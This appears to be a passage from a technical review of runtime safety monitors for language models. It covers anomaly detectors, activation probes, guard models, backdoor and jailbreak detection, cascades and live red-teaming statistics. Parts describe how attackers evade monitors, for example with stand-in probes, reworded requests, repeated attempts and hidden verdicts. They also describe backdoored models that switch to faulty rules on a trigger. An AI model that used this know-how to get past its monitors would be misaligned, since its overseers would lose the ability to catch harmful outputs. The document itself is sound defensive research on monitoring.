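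The frequency-mask detector could still be useful to an operator with few labels, because calibrating it on only about ten labelled examples of each kind raised its AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892. The natural comparison is a probe trained on the same small sample, since Wu and Wei's probes needed few labels on many public safety datasets.

The calibration and test examples also came from the same collections, so the result shows only that labels can correct errors on topics the operator has already noticed. The detector may still fail on new topics. Chen and colleagues do not recommend unsupervised detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones, and they warn that loosening the threshold to reduce false alarms will also make the detector miss more harm.

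### Detecting when a model switches to a faulty rule

An anomaly detector could also look for unusual behaviour by the policy model instead of unusual subjects. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names, and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted detectors on easy questions that the models answered normally, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty mode on harder questions with new names.

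The next table gives average AUROCs for four of the tested scores. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. An attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if researchers altered one part of its computation.

| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
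| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of unfamiliar sparse-autoencoder features | not reported | 0.737 |

Performance depended much more on the task than on the score. On Llama, average AUROCs were between 0.89 and 0.97 for five kinds of arithmetic, but between 0.42 and 0.53 for five other subjects. Llama had failed to learn the two modes properly on three of those subjects, which left little to detect. It had learned them on the other two, city populations and text sentiment, but the detectors still averaged close to 0.5.

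Different scores based on activations also succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. Results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for unfamiliar autoencoder features, so rewriting the activations in a sparse form changed very little here. Attributions gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations didn't improve detection.

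Some of the successes may be due to the names in the prompts. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the single name for each mode with a larger set of names, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better on every task except modular addition. On Mistral, it also did slightly better when both modes gave the same answer (0.828) than when they gave different ones (0.790). A detector that responded mainly to wrong answers should do better when the answers differ.

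Access to unlabelled test data helped. One method looks for directions in which the mixed test data vary more than the trusted data do, and reached an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator could try this on stored traffic, but very rare attacks might add too little variation for the method to detect.

### Measuring changes from layer to layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, needed only 200 clean examples for their detector. It reads the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and calculates how the activation h changes between each layer and the next:

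δ = h(next layer) − h(this layer)

The detector compares each coordinate of this change with its mean μ and standard deviation σ in the clean examples, then combines the results into one score for the layer:

layer score = √ Σ [(δ(i) − μ(i)) / σ(i)]²

The layer score is a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance matrix, so it ignores how the coordinates vary together. For a change with 4,096 coordinates, the detector has to estimate 4,096 variances instead of 8.4 million variances and covariances. With 200 examples, each estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 5%. However, the score can't detect an unusual combination of coordinates that are each within their normal range.

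This produces 28 to 48 layer scores, depending on the model. The detector uses a second Mahalanobis distance to combine them, and this one does account for how the scores vary together. For 32 layers, that requires estimating only 528 variances and covariances, and shrinkage makes the estimates more stable.

Min and colleagues trained backdoors into four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The detector reduced the average success rate of backdoor attacks from nearly 100% to between 0.7% and 9.4%, depending on the model. The highest figure falls to 4.2% after excluding one model that behaved as if triggered even on clean prompts.

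On models without backdoors, the detector flagged 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that told the model to act as an unrestricted AI, and 62% to 100% of jailbreaks that used softer role-play. It also flagged every text instruction injected into emails and coding questions.

False alarms make these results less useful than they sound. The target false positive rate was 10%, but the averages were 12% to 16% in the backdoor tests and 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests. Even at 12%, a monitor would raise about 120,000 false alarms in a million exchanges.

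The detector also seems to respond to unusual instructions more than to harm. The injected text instructions it caught reliably were harmless requests to do a different task. On Llama 3 8B, it flagged only 27% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, compared with 13% of harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5 14B, it flagged 92% of such harmful requests, but that model also had the highest false positive rate, 22%.

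Like the detectors of Chen and colleagues, this one depends on traffic that resembles its calibration data. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions did not carry over to emails or questions about code. For the injection tests, they calibrated the detector on clean examples from the same benchmark. An operator who adds an email assistant to a chatbot would therefore need another set of clean examples for calibration.

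### Larger encoders for embeddings

Ganguly and colleagues repeated their toxicity tests with larger text encoders. The table shows the average AUROC over six datasets of toxic posts and comments. The last row is the one-class SVM version of their own detector. For its first result, this detector combined three small encoders, including the 0.6-billion-parameter one that the other detectors used.

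| Detector | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of the Mahalanobis distance | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Neighbour features with SVM | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Larger encoders usually produce longer vectors (1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 numbers for the standard Qwen3 encoders of these sizes). Two of the three simple detectors improved with larger encoders, which suggests that extra dimensions were not the main obstacle. But the detectors were still unusable as filters. With the largest encoder, the Gaussian mixture flagged 84% to 97% of safe texts when it caught 95% of toxic ones.

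The SVM version's lower scores are harder to interpret, because replacing three encoders with one larger encoder would also change the number of features. Its AUROC rose slightly between 4 and 8 billion parameters, where the number of features shouldn't change.

With the smallest encoder, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.73 on the toxicity datasets, but only 0.22 to 0.54 on six sets of harmful requests. On MaliciousInstruct, a random harmful prompt scored as more normal than a random safe one 78% of the time. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC there from 0.22 to 0.78, but an operator would need labels to know that reversing it helps, and the reversed score would be worse than chance on the toxicity datasets.

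The same distance had reached 0.944 on toxic text when the safe data came only from Alpaca, whereas the benchmark tests used a mixture of four sources. A more varied safe set probably widens the normal region, so that more harmful text falls inside it.

In an extreme case, Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred replies in a dataset of human judgements as safe data and the rejected replies as harmful data. The two replies in a pair often differed only slightly, and some of the "safe" replies contained long lists of profanities. Every method they tried performed at about chance.

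### Dimension or the quality of the representation

The six models Chen and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison of three explanations: the length of the activation, its effective dimension, and how well the representation separates harm from normal variation. In the table, effective dimension is the median within a cluster, and the last three columns are AUROCs.

| Policy model | Numbers per activation | Effective dimension | Mahalanobis distance | Better of the two new detectors | Supervised probe |
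|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1,536 | 36 | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 4,096 | 40.5 | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 22 | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 20 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 17.5 | 0.843 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2,816 | not reported | 0.901 | 0.904 | 0.983 |

The number of dimensions explains the results poorly. Anomaly detection was worst on the model whose activations had the fewest dimensions, and it worked well on the three models with the most. Chen and colleagues fitted their detectors to about 165,000 examples, far more than the 10,000 that are too few to estimate a 4,096-dimensional covariance reliably. This was enough to keep the average squared Mahalanobis distance of new normal data within about 3% of its value on the training data. Ganguly and colleagues had a similar number of examples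 per dimension, with 40,000 texts for 1,024 dimensions, but Mahalanobis distance often performed below chance on their embeddings, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference between the two studies.

Effective dimension predicts AUROC only slightly better. Ministral's clusters had a higher effective dimension than Qwen2's, but its AUROC with the better detector was 0.12 higher. Chen and colleagues also tried a version of the frequency-mask detector that kept the most common features of each cluster instead of one shared set. These are the features behind the low effective dimensions in the table. This version had an average AUROC of 0.790 on the five larger models, compared with 0.904 for the shared set, possibly because it discards features that are usually zero in a cluster, even if an unsafe response activates them.

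Keeping fewer features can still help. Using the shared set of features raised AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-OSS, where it sharply lowered the effective dimension, and by 0.09 on Gemma. On the other four models the difference was at most 0.014. High dimension also makes it harder to estimate a covariance from little data. Min and colleagues could not have estimated a full covariance from 200 examples, and when Ganguly and colleagues tried to estimate a separate covariance around each point, their detector fell to near chance.

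The quality of the representation explains more, if quality means how far harmful inputs stand out from normal variation and not just how much information about harm the representation contains. On Qwen2 1.5B, a supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.982, so the activations contained that information, but the detectors had no labels to find it with.

Results from different layers of the same model support this explanation. On Llama 3, the frequency-mask detector's AUROC for jailbreaks ranged from 0.785 to 0.956 across eight layers, although the activations have 4,096 dimensions at every layer. The researchers had chosen the detector's other settings for the layer that scored best, which probably exaggerates the range.

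Johnston and colleagues measured separation directly by dividing the squared distance between the average normal and average faulty activations by the total variance. If the averages are 2 units apart and the total variance is 400, the ratio is 0.01. No Mahalanobis detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Calculating the ratio requires labelled examples of the anomaly, so an operator can't use it to predict how well a detector will handle an attack that nobody has seen.

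## How hard each monitor is to evade, and what combining monitors gains

Researchers tested most of these anomaly detectors on fixed collections of text. An adaptive attacker, who changes inputs in response to what a monitor does, is harder to detect. How much harder depends on whether the attacker can compute the monitor's score, whether they can see its verdict, and whether they can change what it measures without losing the answer they want.

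### What an attacker can see and change

| What the monitor reads | Can an outsider compute the score? | Can they change it and still get what they want? |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | Usually, because the formulas and tools are public | Often easily, because many wordings have the same meaning |
| Embeddings or verdicts of a public guard model | Yes, exactly, with their own copy | Often, but the new text has to mislead a trained model |
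| Embeddings or verdicts of a private guard model | Only roughly, with a similar guard | As for a public guard, but with less certainty |
| Activations of an open-weight model | The activations exactly, the probe's score roughly | Only through the text, which also determines the answer |
| Activations of a closed model | Only very roughly, with another model | As for an open-weight model |
| Responses and tool calls | As for the guard model that reads them | At a cost, because the harmful content or action still has to arrive |

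Disguising a response can make it much less useful, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4. Tool calls may be even harder to disguise, since an agent can't delete a backup without running something that deletes it.

Whichever representation a monitor watches, an attacker can see its verdict if the operator blocks the answer, but not if the operator only logs the alarm. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, had both visible and hidden safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), its cybersecurity and biology safeguards openly moved users to a less powerful model, while another restriction weakened some answers without telling the user. Critics objected that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask.

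Hiding the verdict does not stop someone from trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of evading the monitor and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The operator would also receive about 99 alarms from the same account. A monitor that misses 1% of attempts can therefore be strong if the operator suspends accounts after a few alarms, but weak if nobody looks at the alarms.

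### Why text limits what an attacker can do to activations

Llama 3.1 8B computes about 131,000 numbers per token, but a user controls only which of roughly 128,000 tokens comes next, and the model's weights determine the numbers that result. An attacker who could edit activations directly could change the one direction a linear probe reads and leave the others almost untouched, but rewording a prompt changes thousands of numbers together, including those the model needs to process the request correctly. If a rewording hides the request from the probe but also stops the model from processing it correctly, the attacker gains nothing.

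Direct editing is mainly useful to researchers as a stress test. It requires running the policy model, and anyone who runs the model can leave the monitor out.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that this link to the model's own computation can make activation monitors harder to bypass than text-only filters. Activation monitors are still vulnerable, because a 50-token prompt has about 10²⁵⁵ possible versions and an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers who optimise against these monitors have defeated them. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes Google uses in production, write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

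### Why secrecy is not robustness

An operator can keep a probe's weights private, but another probe trained on similar data may learn nearly the same direction. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection secrecy gives. They compared four monitors guarding Qwen2.5-7B: two public guard models, an ordinary activation probe, and a new monitor with a secret key. The table shows the share of harmful responses each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate. The informed attacker had a stand-in for the monitor but never saw the real one's verdicts.

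| Monitor | Attacker ignores the monitor | Attacker has a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Secret-key activation monitor | 68% | 37% |

Keeping the probe's weights secret gave little protection, since attacks guided by a separately trained probe still raised evasion from 75% to 93%. The results probably overstate how hard the guards are to evade. The stand-in for both guards was a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, but anyone can download the exact guard and find out in advance what it will flag.

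The secret-key monitor follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The operator draws a random direction from the key, then fine-tunes the policy model so that its activations point along that direction when a response breaks the rules. Because the direction is random, an attacker can't learn it from public data. If the key leaks, the operator can draw a new one but must then fine-tune the model again.

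Under the more successful of the two attacks on each monitor, the key lowers evasion from 88–93% to 68%. Aremu and colleagues emphasise a larger drop, from at least 79% to 37%, but the 37% applies only when the attacker tries to fool the keyed monitor, and an attacker who ignores it succeeds 68% of the time. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on six of seven capability benchmarks, by up to 2.2 percentage points. Nobody tested attackers who could see the monitor's verdicts.

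*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reported that activation monitors withstood attack better than text classifiers at every level of access, and that the two made uncorrelated errors. In the newer test, however, the probe did worse than both guards when the attacker had a stand-in. It did better than both when the attacker ignored the monitor, but it beat both on only one of three other types of attack that ignored the monitor.

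### Requests that nobody adapted to the monitor

A monitor can miss harmful requests even when the person writing them doesn't know the monitor exists. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) trained classifiers on word statistics, general-purpose embeddings and activations, using 2,000 examples per class, then tested them on reworded harmful prompts. The last column compares the classifiers at matched false-alarm rates.

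| What the monitor reads | AUROC, familiar prompts | Reworded harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | 0.96 to 0.98 | 24% |
| Embeddings | 0.98 to 0.99 | 33% |
| Activations (linear probe) | at least 0.998 | 31% |
| Policy model's probability of starting a refusal | not reported | 31% |

Activation monitors had the highest AUROC on familiar prompts but no clear advantage over embedding monitors on reworded ones. Both caught about as many harmful prompts as the policy models refused without a monitor. With only 500 examples per class, the best activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.77 on reworded prompts, compared with 0.80 for embeddings.

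A monitor adds most when it catches requests that the policy model would otherwise answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, collected 647 harmful requests and wrote each in three versions that kept the intent but stated it more or less explicitly. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the most explicit versions and 340 of the least explicit. For 344 requests, the model refused the most explicit version but answered a softer one. For 86% of these, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

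At a 1% false positive rate, the monitors missed between 153 and 321 of the 344. The best was gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model with 120 billion parameters, and the worst was Llama Guard 3. An attention probe missed 259 and a linear probe missed 270.

Karne's measurements suggest why reading the policy model's internals did not help. One monitor scores how closely a prompt's activations resemble those of known harmful prompts, and flags prompts that score more than 2.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Requests the model refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9, depending on the wording, but requests it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5. The model represented the more softly worded versions as less harmful, so a monitor that relied on that representation tended to miss them too.

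### Recorded attacks on probes and text classifiers

A probe can do much better when its developers train it for one well-defined danger. Cunningham and colleagues compared the Claude Sonnet 4 probe with two text classifiers on their roughly 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons-related information. One classifier was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was about a third of that size. Each monitor's threshold was set so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

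The probe beat the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the larger one. Only about 1.4% of the attempts got a harmful answer past the probe. The test counted an attempt as blocked if the monitor flagged it at any point in the response. It also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it did not cover the very long inputs that defeated some of Google's probes.

The researchers also used the Spearman rank correlation to measure how similarly the monitors ranked the attempts by suspiciousness. It is 1 if two monitors rank the attempts in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger text classifier than between the two text classifiers. All three were trained on similar data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs and how they process them.

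Averaging the probe's logit with the larger text classifier's let fewer attacks through than either monitor alone. It also worked better than averaging the two text classifiers, which needed more compute. The researchers chose the weights on the same attempts they used to measure the result, which could have exaggerated the gain, but equal weights did almost as well.

Recorded attempts are useful for comparing monitors because every monitor faces the same attacks. But the attackers could not respond to the probe's verdicts, so the 1.4% doesn't estimate how often a determined person would succeed against the probe.

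### When two monitors are better than one

Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of attacks and flag 1% of safe cases. An operator can act when either monitor raises an alarm or only when both do. Under either rule, the share of attacks caught and safe cases flagged depends on how often both monitors are wrong about the same cases.

| Rule | Independent mistakes: attacks caught | Independent mistakes: safe cases flagged | Identical mistakes: attacks caught | Identical mistakes: safe cases flagged |
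|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor flags | 99% | 1.99% | 90% | 1% |
| Both monitors flag | 81% | 0.01% | 90% | 1% |

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) says that acting on either monitor's alarm helps when the monitors miss different attacks, and requiring both alarms helps when they raise different false alarms. Its example combines an activation monitor with a handwritten rule on a simple grammar task. The activation monitor's false positive rate rose from 1% to 4% on reworded sentences. Requiring both alarms kept the false positive rate at zero without missing any true cases, but real attacks are much harder to describe with a rule.

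Flagging a request when either monitor raises an alarm nearly doubles the false alarms if the two monitors' false alarms are independent. To stay within the original 1%, the operator has to raise both monitors' alarm thresholds, and each then misses more attacks. Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors at this 1% limit. The table shows how many of the 344 requests got past each of four pairs. Averaging here means taking the mean of how high each monitor ranks the request relative to ordinary prompts.

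| Pair | Better monitor alone | Either flags | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 163 | 133 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and attention probe | 153 | 201 | 192 |
| Qwen3Guard and linear probe | 245 | 274 | 225 |
| Qwen3Guard and attention probe | 245 | 275 | 237 |

Flagging a request when either of two monitors raised an alarm never beat using gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and averaging two monitors' scores beat it for only one pair. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Shared blind spots don't fully explain the result. If the mistakes of gpt-oss-safeguard and the attention probe were independent, the pair would have let through 203 requests, and it let through 201. It still did worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, because the stricter thresholds lost more detections than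 the weaker monitor added.

Averaging worked better when the two monitors were about equally good. Qwen3Guard alone missed 245 requests and the linear probe alone missed 270, while their average missed 225. This fits Anthropic's result, where the probe was nearly as strong as the text classifier. The two experiments also differ in that Karne's monitors read only requests and covered many kinds of harm, while Anthropic's read responses too and were trained for a single domain.

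Better training data helped much more than any pairing of monitors. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness, it caught 89% of the held-out requests that the model answered, up from 24%.

A monitor can also back up a policy model whose refusals have weakened. Guan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B safety training, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. Known jailbreaks then worked half the time. Blocking the responses that a probe flagged cut their success rate to 4.2% and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. These jailbreaks were not adapted to the probe either.

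### How a cascade saves computation

Running a large text classifier on every exchange is expensive. In Anthropic's production system, a probe reads every exchange as the model writes it and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is −0.7. With a threshold of zero, the exchange continues. If the classifier's logit is 3 instead, the final score is 2.45 and the system stops the response.

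The probe can be far more sensitive than a monitor that blocks users directly, because its alarm only triggers a second check. In the month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to that check, and the complete system flagged and refused 0.05%.

The system needs about 40 times less computation than Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier running alone. A newer, better-optimised text classifier accounts for a factor of about three, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 14. An earlier cascade used a small text classifier for the first check, which took up 77% of the cascade's computation. With a probe instead, the first check adds almost no computation.

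The disadvantage of a cascade is that the text classifier never receives an attack that the probe fails to escalate. If the probe escalates 97% of attacks and the final score catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 92%. The operator therefore has to test both the complete system and the probe alone at its escalation threshold.

Kramár and colleagues instead rely on their probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and send only uncertain cases to a Gemini model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The combination could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

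Under this rule, an attack that the probe confidently scores as safe gets through. The probe and Flash caught short, plainly worded attacks equally well, but on a set of disguised requests written by another language model, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. An operator who expects such requests could send more low-scoring cases to Flash, but this would reduce the saving.

### Live red-teaming and its uncertainty

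In live red-teaming, people attack the working system and can change their approach after every refusal. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system over an estimated 1,736 hours, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious failure, defined as getting answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and no attack got answers to all eight.

One failure in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 5.1 per million, the lowest of the four systems that Anthropic tested. A single event is very little evidence, however. If failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the expected number of failures, μ, at which one or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

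e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.57

The lower end is the expected number at which at least one failure would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.025

Dividing both by 198,000 gives 0.1 to 28.1 failures per million attempts. The same method gives the other intervals in the table.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million | 95% interval | Refusals in production | Relative computing cost |
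|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade of probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

All four intervals overlap, but two systems can still differ when that happens, so comparing them directly is a better check. If the production system and the oldest one were equally vulnerable, the production system would have had at most one of their 14 combined failures about 15% of the time. If it and either of the other two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this good would occur by chance more than half the time.

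If a new system cut failures from 10 to 5 per million, a test would need about 4.6 million attempts against each system to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That is 23 times the number made against the production system. The true uncertainty is also larger than the intervals show, because attempts by the same person are not independent.

Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the later systems may be better than their failure rates suggest. But the production system refused more traffic than the earlier cascade, which could account for part of any gain in robustness.

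Failing to find an attack that gets all eight questions answered doesn't mean that none exists. The bounty programme found no such attack on the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts working outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The saving in computation is much more certain, because measuring it doesn't depend on counting rare failures. The production system uses a small fraction of the computation its predecessors did, and red-teamers have found no sign that it is easier to evade.

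### Repairing a monitor after a bypass

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, following a report of a possible way around its safeguards. In its post on restoring access, Anthropic says the technique enabled only routine defensive security work. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure applies to a known technique and can't predict how well the classifier will block a new one.

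An operator can prepare for unknown techniques by blocking more than necessary. Anthropic calls the extra blocked area a safety margin, and a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more harm but also stops more legitimate work. For biology, Anthropic began with a very broad classifier so that it could release Fable 5 without waiting for a more precise one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August, after rewriting the rules behind the classifier.
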